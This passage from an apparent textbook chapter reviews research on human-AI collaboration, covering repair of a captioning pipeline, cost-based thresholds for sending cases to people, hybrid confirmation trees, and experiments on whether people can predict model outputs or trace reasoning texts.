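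Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried this on a system from 2015 that writes captions for photographs. The system has three components:

- The detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
- The language model turns these words into 500 possible captions without seeing the photograph.
- The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

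Mechanical Turk workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs, with five judgments each, and found 57.8% satisfactory. Other workers then supplied the output that a repaired component would have given. Nushi and colleagues put these corrections into the system, reran the remaining steps and had workers rate the new captions. The table shows the results.

| Repaired component | What workers did | Cost of repair | Satisfactory captions |
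|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.8% |
| Detector | Added and removed words | $450 | 68.0% |
| Language model | Marked captions that were implausible or badly written | $900 | 59.3% |
| Reranker | Chose up to three of the ten best captions | $250 | 73.6% |
| All three | All of the above | $1,600 | 86.9% |

Rating the final captions cost another $250, which brings the full procedure to $1,850, or $1.85 per photograph. The language model cost the most to check because workers made three judgments of plausibility and three of fluency for each of up to 10,000 captions. The reranker task used five judgments per photograph. The published cost table lists three judgments per photograph for the detector, but its totals match five.

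Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best component to improve. The repair showed that the system had often written a good caption but failed to choose it. For 80.8% of the photographs, workers found at least one suitable caption among the ten best. No one could tell from the original score of 57.8% whether the system was failing to write good captions or failing to choose them.

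Repairs could also make the result worse. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, satisfaction fell slightly, to 57.1%. In one case, workers removed the wrongly detected word "computer" from the list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. A developer who improved the detector without changing the language model would sometimes get worse captions.

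The gains in the table are larger than an engineer should expect, because human corrections simulate a nearly perfect component. The reranker's figure is especially favourable, since one group of workers picked the captions they liked and another group rated them. The procedure works only if people can read what the components pass to each other. It would suit the system that checks claims about tap water, because people could correct its list of sources or its "supports" and "refutes" marks and then see whether the verdict changes.

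### Which photographs the system gets wrong

When people correct the word list for a photograph, they also describe what it contains. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, reused the corrected lists to find when the captions fail. Their method, Pandora, groups photographs with similar lists into 30 topics and reports satisfaction for each. Satisfaction was 80.0% for baseball and 100% for vegetables, but only 45.5% for a topic with men, phones and ties. Nine of the ten published topics scored above the overall 57.8%, so many of the failures probably lie in the 20 topics that the paper leaves out.

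Comparing human descriptions with the detector's also showed that the detector reported things that were not in the photographs. When Pandora grouped photographs by the workers' words, 80.0% of captions in the baseball topic were satisfactory, compared with 62.8% when it used the detector's words. The captions were good when the photograph really showed baseball, but the detector apparently also reported baseball where there was none. It reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, although only 3.8% contained one.

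Pandora then trains a decision tree for each topic to predict whether people will find a caption satisfactory. According to one tree for baseball photographs, the caption was usually wrong if the detector also identified a kite. A reader can use such a rule to decide when to check a caption.

With workers' descriptions, the topic trees predicted satisfaction correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a single tree covering all photographs. Part of this advantage comes from knowing the topic. In the ten published topics, always guessing the more common outcome would be right about 71% of the time on average, and the trees were right about 81%. The tree for trains did no better than this guessing strategy.

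Trees that used the detector's words did slightly better overall, at 78.6%. Predicting failures therefore does not require human descriptions, although people still have to rate the captions used to train the trees. The workers' words add a description that makes sense to users, who know whether their photograph shows a kitchen but not what the detector reported.

### Failures that are rare or go unreported

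Thirty topics leave only about 33 photographs each, and a rare failure may not appear at all. If a failure affects a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that a random sample of $n$ cases misses it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A failure that affects one photograph in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. Collecting about ten examples would take 10,000 photographs. Running the full repair procedure on that many would cost $18,500 at Nushi and colleagues' prices. It would be cheaper to have workers rate only the final captions, for $2,500, and then diagnose the bad ones.

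Another approach starts from failures that people have already noticed. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), people describe individual failures, and a tool called Deblinder helps developers find similar cases. This avoids a weakness of Pandora, which can only find failures that its automatic grouping brings together. However, developers must do more manual analysis, and the paper suggests using methods like Pandora to check possible patterns in the reports.

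Reports also miss failures that users don't notice or don't bother to mention. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and sorted the failures into eight types. They found that 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the chatbots' answers from 2024 with answers from three current models, there were far fewer failures, but most were still invisible. A developer who relies on complaints would therefore miss most failures, and the ones users complain about may not be typical of the rest.

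### Checking descriptions that a program wrote

Programs, rather than people, increasingly supply the descriptions. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues write in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that defining concepts by hand takes domain knowledge and example images, while many automatic methods produce noisy concepts. People therefore have to check what the program found.

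The value of a check depends on what the checkers can see and change. For *ConEx* (2026), participants rated automatically extracted lists of concepts for ten classes of image. Out of 10, the lists averaged 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. Participants did not correct the lists, so the check measured their quality without improving it. By contrast, the investor who replaced eight of Rule Forest's machine-written questions changed the model itself, and the model's results could then show whether the edit had helped.

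A high score for fit is also weak evidence of what the model relies on. People would rate "fins" and "grey skin" as a good fit for the class "shark" even if the network recognised sharks by the water around them. In a stricter check, people would use a description to predict whether the model will classify each new image correctly, and researchers would compare those predictions with the model's results.

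## The cost and accuracy of sending cases to people

If developers can tell which cases a model is likely to get wrong, they can pay people to judge those cases and let the model decide the rest. A common rule is to ask a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Another is to have a person judge every case and to ask a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. Under both rules, developers spend money to avoid errors, and they can use basic probability to work out when this is worth the expense.

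### Setting a confidence threshold

A classifier usually attaches a probability to its answer, called its *confidence*. Suppose a wrong verdict on the tap-water claim does $3 of damage, and an expert who is always right charges 30 cents to check it. If the model's confidence is $c$, keeping its verdict costs $3 \times (1-c)$ dollars on average. That is less than 30 cents only if $c$ is above 0.9. In general, if an error costs $E$ and a judgment costs $J$, the threshold is

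$$t = 1 - \frac{J}{E}$$

*Towards Reliable Hybrid Human-Machine Classifiers* (Sayin Günel, 2022) derives the same rule in other units. Handing a case to a person is worth 0, a correct automatic answer is worth 1, and an error is worth $-k$. Keeping the model's answer is better than handing the case over if $c - k(1-c)$ is positive, so the threshold is $k/(k+1)$. In the water example, a correct automatic verdict saves 30 cents and a wrong one loses $2.70, so $k$ is 9 and the threshold is again 0.9.

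People make mistakes, so if the person is right with probability $h$, the threshold falls to $h - J/E$. With a person who is right 85% of the time, the system should keep any verdict with a confidence above 0.75. If that person charged $1.20, the threshold would be 0.45. A yes/no classifier is always at least 50% confident in the answer it prefers, so asking that person would never be worthwhile. $h$ also has to be the person's accuracy on the cases they will actually receive, which are often hard for people too. In the 2020 lie-detection experiment, people brought no visible gain on the statements the classifier was unsure about.

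These formulas work only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of its answers with 90% confidence are right. Suppose its confidence is 95% on each of 1,000 claims, but only 800 of its verdicts are right. The rule keeps all the verdicts because the expected 50 errors would cost $150, less than the $300 for expert review. But the 200 actual errors cost $600, and the expert would have prevented them.

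Sayin Günel measured how much poor calibration reduces the value of classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews of electronics are positive. The table gives the average value per review for each model when cases with confidence below the threshold $k/(k+1)$ go to people.

| Model | Accuracy | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 4 | Value at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SieBERT, a large neural network | 84.2% | 0.69 | 0.22 | −0.71 |
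| GPT-3, with extra training | 82.0% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 76.2% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

SieBERT is the most accurate of the three models, yet at $k = 10$ a company would be better off without it. Its value would have been −0.74 if it had handed over no cases, so the threshold made almost no difference. Apparently SieBERT was highly confident even when it was wrong. GPT-3 did better, although Sayin Günel suspects that its training data included these old reviews. All three models are several generations old, so the table doesn't show how well current models are calibrated. It does show that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model that will hand over some of its cases.

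Instead of relying on the formula, developers can try different thresholds on labeled examples and keep the one with the highest value. In nearly all of Sayin Günel's tests, this did at least as well as the theoretical threshold. In one test on hate speech, the best choice for most values of $k$ was to send everything to people. Standard measures of calibration can miss such problems because they average over the whole range of confidence. If the threshold is 0.8, the system accepts an answer whether its confidence is 0.85 or 0.999, but it also accepts an answer at 0.82 that should have been at 0.70 and gone to a person.

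### Asking until the answer is clear enough

A system can also collect judgments one at a time until the answer is certain enough. *Crowd-Machine Collaboration for Item Screening* (Krivosheev, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to literature reviews, where researchers screen many papers against criteria such as "exclude papers that do not study adults 85+ years old". Existing classifiers first estimate the probability that a criterion rules a paper out. Crowd workers then vote, and each vote shifts the odds according to the worker's accuracy, as in weighted voting.

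The system excludes the paper once the probability passes 99%. With workers who are right 75% of the time, each vote to exclude triples the odds. If the classifiers put the probability at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, three such votes raise the odds to 243 to 1, which is above 99%. Without classifiers, the system would start from the share of papers that the criterion usually rules out, and if that share is 30%, it would need five votes. The system also chooses which criterion to ask about next, and it leaves a paper to experts if the crowd is unlikely to settle it cheaply.

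Krivosheev and colleagues measured workers' accuracy in real screening tasks, then simulated screening 1,000 papers with four criteria and ten classifiers. Classifiers with accuracies from 50% to 95% cut the price by 7.4% to 53.7% compared with using the crowd alone, at a similar level of error. When the accuracies ranged from 30% to 70%, the savings shrank to about a quarter. These figures exclude the cost of building the classifiers, which could easily cancel a saving of 7%.

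Savings were largest when the classifiers made different mistakes. Starting from even odds, if three independent classifiers are each 90% accurate and all vote to exclude a paper, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 9 to 1, but a system that assumes independence will still calculate 729 to 1 and stop collecting votes.

*Combining Crowd and Machines for Multi-predicate Item Screening* (Krivosheev, Casati and colleagues, 2019) found that when classifiers shared many errors and decided without the crowd, making each classifier more accurate led the system to lose *more* of the relevant papers. Greater accuracy gave their joint vote more weight, so their shared mistakes passed the 99% threshold more often. The hybrid method largely avoids this because it always requires at least one human vote.

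The 2019 paper also gives some reason to doubt that experts are always right. Krivosheev and colleagues had 147 workers cast 3,000 votes on 100 papers and compared the results with their own decisions. In about half of the disagreements, either the crowd was right or the correct decision was debatable.

### Giving people and machines different questions

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020), in *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks*, divided the work by question instead of by case. An item was suitable only if it met two conditions, for instance that an Amazon review was about a book and was negative. The crowd judged one condition and a classifier judged the other. Ramírez and colleagues tried both arrangements and reported the better result for each task. The table gives F1 scores, which are close to 1 only if a system finds most of the suitable items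 and accepts few unsuitable ones.

| Task | Crowd | Classifier | One condition each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on exercise games in virtual reality | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Papers on inequality among older adults | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Negative reviews of books | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Attacks in Wikipedia discussions | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Ramírez and colleagues conclude that even this simple collaboration performs solidly, but the classifier alone was best at screening papers, and the crowd alone was best at the other two tasks. An item has to meet both conditions, so judging either one poorly makes the combined result worse, as happened with the Wikipedia comments. The classifiers learned from only about a hundred examples per task and date from 2020 or earlier, so the table is a weak guide to which tasks suit machines today. A developer would have to test both the classifier and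 the crowd on a task before dividing it between them.

### Asking a second person after a disagreement

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that does not need calibrated confidence. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person therefore approves every final answer.

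Let $h$ be the probability that a person is right and $m$ the probability that the AI is right, and suppose that all errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, which has probability $hm$.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: $h(1-m)h$.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: $(1-h)mh$.

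Adding these gives the accuracy of the tree:

$$h^2 + 2h(1-h)m$$

The first person judges every case and the second only the disagreements, so the average number of human judgments per case is

$$1 + h(1-m) + (1-h)m$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and uses an average of 1.38 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three people that stops once two agree is right 78.4% of the time and uses an average of 2.42.

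The formula for the majority vote is the same with $h$ in place of $m$, so the tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the AI is more accurate than one person. If the AI and one person are equally accurate, the tree is as accurate as the vote and needs exactly one fewer judgment per case. That could matter in breast cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. If the radiologists and the AI were each right 90% of the time, the tree and the vote would both be right 97.2% of the time, but the tree would need 1.18 readings per image and the vote 2.18.

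### When people make a better AI worse

If the AI is right 90% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 86.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. Following each path through the tree shows why.

| Path | Share of cases (AI 80% accurate) | Right | Share of cases (AI 90% accurate) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person agrees with the AI | 62% | 90% | 66% | 95% |
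| Second person sides with the AI | 21% | 80% | 21% | 90% |
| Both people overrule the AI | 17% | 58% | 13% | 38% |

The tree departs from the AI's answer only in the last row. When the AI is 80% accurate, two people who overrule it are right slightly more often than not, so they improve the result. When it is 90% accurate, they are usually wrong. The break-even point is the AI accuracy at which overruling it neither helps nor harms:

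$$m = \frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}$$

This is also the probability that two people are right when they agree with each other. For people who are right 70% of the time, it is about 84.5%. The tree beats both the majority vote and the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%.

The break-even point rises quickly with human skill, from 69% for people who are right 60% of the time to 94% for those who are right 80% of the time and almost 99% for those who are right 90% of the time. By this calculation, skilled people can still improve a very good AI.

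### Results on real judgments

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people and an AI had answered the same yes/no questions. They formed every possible pair of people for each case, put the AI's answer between theirs and calculated what the tree would have decided. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained over a majority of three people.

| Task | People | AI | Gain |
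|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a skin microscope | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | Winner of a detection contest | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant is arrested again | 400 Mechanical Turk workers | Regression on age and number of past crimes | 2.3 |
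| World events (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 111 Mechanical Turk workers | Statistical forecast | 10.4 |
| World events (ForecastBench) | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the vote, and it was more accurate than even a majority of 15 people on all six tasks. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on every task. On the arrest data, the AI was a formula with two inputs and was only slightly more accurate than a single person, yet consulting people still lowered its accuracy.

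These gains depend on a favourable cutoff, the probability above which an AI's output counts as a "yes". Berger and colleagues used the cutoff that made the tree most accurate, though the results stayed much the same when they chose the cutoff on some cases and tested it on others. Accuracy is also a questionable goal for the skin images, because only 20 of each 100 showed melanoma, so saying "yes" less often can raise accuracy while missing cancers. However, on every task at least one cutoff let the tree catch more true cases than the vote, with fewer false alarms.

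The cutoff also lets an organisation choose which kind of error to avoid, which a majority vote of three people does not. If the AI always answers "false" about claims, only one of the two people has to agree for the verdict to be "false". With people who are right 70% of the time, this catches 91% of false claims but also labels 51% of true ones false. If the AI never answers "false", both people have to say so, and the figures drop to 49% and 9%. Cutoffs in between give intermediate results.

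### What shared errors do

The tree does better in theory than in the data because the theory assumes that people judge cases independently. People tend to find the same cases difficult, so a second person often repeats the first person's mistake. Berger and colleagues model this by assuming that the second person copies the first with a certain probability and otherwise judges independently.

In the earlier example, people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If the second person copies the first half the time, the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 76.3%, below that of the AI alone. If the third person in a majority vote copies in the same way, the vote's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 72.1%. The tree is still more accurate than the vote, as it was on all six real tasks. The break-even point drops from 84.5% to about 75%, because agreement between two people is now weaker evidence that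 they are right.

In five of the six datasets, people's answers did resemble other people's more than the AI's, after allowing for chance agreement. The arrest data were the exception, by a small margin. An AI that shares people's mistakes causes a different problem, because the first person and the AI then agree on a wrong answer and nobody calls in the second person. When people closely resemble both each other and the AI, no level of AI accuracy lets the tree beat both the vote and the AI alone.

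All six results come from recalculations using judgments that people had made for other purposes. The calculation assumes that the second person doesn't realise the case is disputed and isn't swayed by seeing the AI's answer first, though either could happen in a working system.

### What better and cheaper models change

The cost of running a system now depends almost entirely on how often it uses human judgments. The language model that judged startup founders in 2025 answered a few dozen questions about each founder for a quarter of a cent. One person's verdict, at 30 cents, costs more than a hundred times as much.

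A more accurate model reduces the cost of human judgments far more under the confidence rule than under the tree. The rule's threshold depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a judgment and the person's accuracy, but not on how good the model is, so a better model passes it more often. If a calibrated model passes it on 900 of 1,000 claims, people judge only the other 100. The tree always needs at least one judgment per case. With people who are right 70% of the time, it would average 1.3 judgments per case even if the AI were perfect. Its accuracy could not exceed 91%, because two mistaken people would still overrule the AI in 9% of cases.

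On all six of Berger and colleagues' tasks, the AI was already accurate enough that adding people no longer helped. The newest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024. Where newer models are more accurate on the same tasks, the tree will fall further behind the AI alone unless people improve too. Berger and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined the results of many experiments and found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone.

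Berger and colleagues still recommend the tree for settings where an AI may not decide by itself. They argue that the law, professional guidelines and public trust often demand a person's approval in medicine and the courts, and that AI systems can fail unexpectedly. These are serious reasons, but if people are 70% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the formulas show that the tree would use 1,340 human judgments per thousand claims and make 32 more errors than the AI alone. An organisation that accepts this does so for accountability, and it should not describe the extra judgments as a way to improve accuracy.

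The balance of cost and accuracy would change if people knew something the AI did not, such as what a patient said during an examination. The six datasets offer little evidence of this, because people and AI mostly worked from the same images, videos or case files. On such tasks, a person's main advantage would have to be better judgment, which is where models have improved most.

### What a case's path makes transparent

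Both rules leave a record that is easy to disclose. Under the confidence rule, the record shows that a person decided the water claim because the model's confidence was 0.72, below the threshold of 0.75. Under the tree, it shows whether one or two people judged the claim and whether they overruled the AI.

The path also indicates how far to trust a verdict. In the example with an 80% accurate AI, a verdict is right 90% of the time when the first person agreed with the AI, but only 58% of the time when it overrules the AI. The two verdicts would look equally firm to a reader who didn't know the path. The formulas assume independent errors, so a publisher would have to check a sample of past verdicts on each path before giving such figures.

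The path does not show why people judged as they did, so the system would still have to collect their reasons separately, for instance as copied excerpts. Splitting a compound question can also reveal part of the reason. When Ramírez and colleagues asked workers about two conditions separately within one task, the answers showed which condition an item had failed. Overall F1 scores rose on three of five tasks, by up to 18%, and fell slightly on the other two. Workers typically needed 37 to 54 seconds per item, compared with 23 to 34 seconds for the single compound question, so paying them fairly costs more.

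Unlike the tree, the confidence rule leaves the model's confident mistakes unrecorded, because no person sees the cases on which the model is confident. Sayin Günel describes earlier projects that asked people to hunt for such mistakes. A simpler safeguard is to send people a random sample of the confident cases as well. If the model keeps 900 of 1,000 claims, checking one in ten adds 90 judgments to the 100 that people already make. That nearly doubles the cost of human judgments, but it lets developers check whether the model is still accurate enough above the confidence threshold they set.

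## Can people predict what a model will do?

Someone can read Flock's questions or correct a bird classifier's concepts and still not know how the model will handle the next case. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the model's output. How well people can do this is called *simulatability*. By this measure, an explanation helps if people who have seen it predict the output better than people who have not.

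### Two kinds of test

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, participants see a new case and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case with the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that case.

Suppose a model labels the claim about the city's tap water false and explains that the post names no laboratory. In a forward test, participants might predict the model's verdict on a new post about a school closure. In a counterfactual test, they might predict whether the model would still answer "false" if the water post named a laboratory. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, and a participant who believed that reason will probably predict wrongly.

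In both versions, the effect of an explanation is a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

If participants who see explanations correctly predict 80% of a model's outputs, the model may simply be easy to predict. The test therefore needs a group, or a first round, without explanations for comparison. The cases must also be new, because participants can remember outputs they have already seen.

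The explanation also must not reveal the model's answer. A participant who reads "This post is false because the city published clean results" can copy the verdict without learning anything about the model. Researchers can avoid this by showing explanations only while participants are learning, or by using explanations that don't reveal the answer.

### Knowing the subject without knowing the model

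Even with these controls, an explanation can improve people's predictions by teaching them about the subject instead of the model. Suppose a participant knows nothing about the model and expects it to give whatever answer she thinks is right. If she is right about a share $k$ of the claims, the model is right about a share $r$, and their mistakes are unrelated, she predicts the model correctly when both are right or both are wrong:

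$$kr + (1-k)(1-r)$$

Suppose a model correctly judges about 80% of claims on water quality and a participant correctly judges about 60%. She then correctly predicts 56% of the model's verdicts. After she reads explanations that mention the legal limit for lead and how laboratories measure it, she correctly judges about 95% of the claims. The table shows how well she then predicts the model's verdicts.

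| Claims in the test | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model gets right | 60% | 95% |
| Claims the model gets wrong | 40% | 5% |
| All claims, 80% of which the model gets right | 56% | 77% |
| A balanced set, half right and half wrong | 50% | 50% |

Her score on all claims rises by 21 points, although she has learned only about water. She has become much worse at predicting the model's mistakes, but they are too rare to affect the total. A balanced set of cases shows the problem, because when $r$ is one half the formula gives 50% whatever she knows about the subject.

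### Experiments before the current language models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (first circulated in 2018, published in 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people predict a model's output better when the model is simpler or when they can see more of how it works. The models estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weight of each feature, and others saw only the apartment's features and the model's price estimate.

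In the first experiment, 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers each saw one version of the model or, in a comparison group, no model. Those with a model studied ten apartments and then predicted the model's price for twelve others. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices most accurately. Those who could see all eight weights of the eight-feature model were less accurate, even though the whole model was visible to them. This is unsurprising, since it is hard to add up eight weighted numbers in one's head.

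*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used forward and counterfactual tests to compare five ways of explaining a classifier. Participants made just over 2,100 predictions, before and after seeing explanations, about the outputs of models that classified film reviews or tabular data about people. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from the test cases and balanced the test cases between right and wrong outputs, so that participants could not reliably predict the outputs just by knowing the correct answers.

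Only two explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one of the model's predictions, improved participants' predictions on the tables but not clearly on the reviews. A method that compared a case with typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped them.

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 crowd workers images that a classifier had got wrong, together with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given. Some workers also saw machine-generated pictures meant to explain the output. Because all the workers knew the correct label, they could not score higher just by recognising the object. The pictures lowered average accuracy by roughly 10%.

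These experiments used classifiers that are now several generations old, so they provide little evidence about how predictable current systems are. They did show that researchers can't assume an explanation works just because it looks sensible.

### How often researchers run such tests

Most papers on explainable AI do not appear to test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those papers and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of all the papers found.

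The true share is probably higher. The published search terms combine "human" or "user" with words such as "test", "trial" and "evaluation", but not with "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study with 200 participants" would not be among the 253. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people. They also cite an earlier review of different literature, in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users.

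The tests researchers do run are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable. Others compared the method's explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors.

### What people learn from a partly wrong explanation

When researchers evaluate explanations without participants, they usually measure *correctness*, or how closely an explanation matches what the model relied on. They assume that more correct explanations give people a better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using explanations whose correctness they controlled exactly.

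Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. There was no real model. Baer and colleagues generated each line by combining random ups and downs with one bump that covered 15% of its length. An upward bump meant class A and a downward bump class B. The random part contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily pick out the bump that mattered.

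A coloured band, similar to a saliency map, marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the class. At 100% correctness, the band covered the whole bump. In the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the band to one side so that it overlapped 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump. Even a fully correct band did not reveal the answer, because it showed where the bump was but not that its direction mattered.

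Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree on Prolific and assigned each to one level of correctness. Participants made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback, where guessing would score 50%, and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
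|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, participants performed close to chance and significantly worse than with fully correct explanations. Performance was 6.6 points lower with 85% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, but this comparison was inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a 14.8-point loss to a small gain.

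Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. That is plausible, but average accuracy at 70% was only about four points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. The lack of further decline may reflect the limits of the scale as much as how people learn.

Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed close to 50%. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations seem to have lowered the average by reducing the number of people who found the rule, rather than by making everyone slightly worse. This would also explain why so few participants in those groups could name the pattern.

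At 70% correctness, the band missed the bump by only 9 of its 30 points. Someone who already knew to look for a bump could probably still have used the band, so the harm may have come mainly during practice, when people were trying to work out what the bands had in common. The experiment cannot confirm this, because each participant's explanations were as correct in testing as in practice. A future experiment could teach people with correct explanations and then test them with shifted ones.

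The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether a 55% correct band misled participants or just didn't help them. Its results apply to one simple rule and one kind of error. Real explanation methods can be noisy or biased in other ways, and researchers usually don't know how correct the explanations are, since different measures of correctness can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

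Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for the prediction test. When explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Ratings were related to prediction accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well, so people who had not understood the AI could not reliably tell that they hadn't.

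### When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers in fluent sentences, which are much easier to read than a coloured band. But a convincing explanation may give reasons that had no influence on the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations still help people predict what the model will do.

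The experiment used GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Twenty-eight volunteers, who knew GPT-4 only as a "robot", saw a question, the robot's answer, and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it again after reading its explanation of the original answer. Some explanations were *chains of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Others were justifications that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

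Hong and Roth created seven follow-ups for each of 50 questions. Three were free rewrites of the question by language models. The other four made specific changes, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds", adding background facts or altering an assumption behind the question.

The accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. This is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth overstate the result when they write in their summary that explanations consistently improved people's predictions. The largest gain was six points, for follow-ups with added facts, but accuracy fell by two points on those written by GPT-3.5 and did not change on those written by Llama 3.3. Participants apparently answered the same follow-up twice, so some of the gain may also have come from a second chance to think.

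Among people who read the explanations, confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but accuracy hardly improved. This could be harmful if it makes users less likely to check what the model does.

The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help people predict a model's answer. One participant read that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school because certain programmes offer free meals only to eligible students, and could apply that criterion to the follow-up question. Other explanations misled participants with persuasive details that did not determine the model's answer. In Hong and Roth's example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

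People did worst when the follow-up question changed an assumption. They correctly predicted 36% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 40% with them, while guessing would score 50%. They apparently had a firm but wrong idea of how GPT-4 would react to the change, and reading its explanations of its answers to the original questions did little to correct that idea.

### Tracing a model's written reasoning

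Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and readers may take these as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text affected later ones.

The study used 30 texts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved simple arithmetic problems. To test whether one sentence affected a later one, the researchers removed it, kept all the other sentences before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the removed sentence had affected the original. The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance variation could not cause the difference.

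Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. In each question, they had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had affected the target sentence. They also saw a hint showing how the target changed when that earlier sentence was removed. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time per question made a significant difference.

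One of the problems shows why the task is hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to calculate the total distance. It restates the problem, remarks that it should break this down step by step, and later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing the remark changes what the model writes, but removing the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint does not, presumably because the problem itself also gives the length. A reader might still connect the later statement with that earlier sentence, since both give the length.

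Agreement between participants also didn't reliably indicate the right answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. Participants answered 37.8% of questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% for Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, so its texts appear to have led readers to the wrong sentences.

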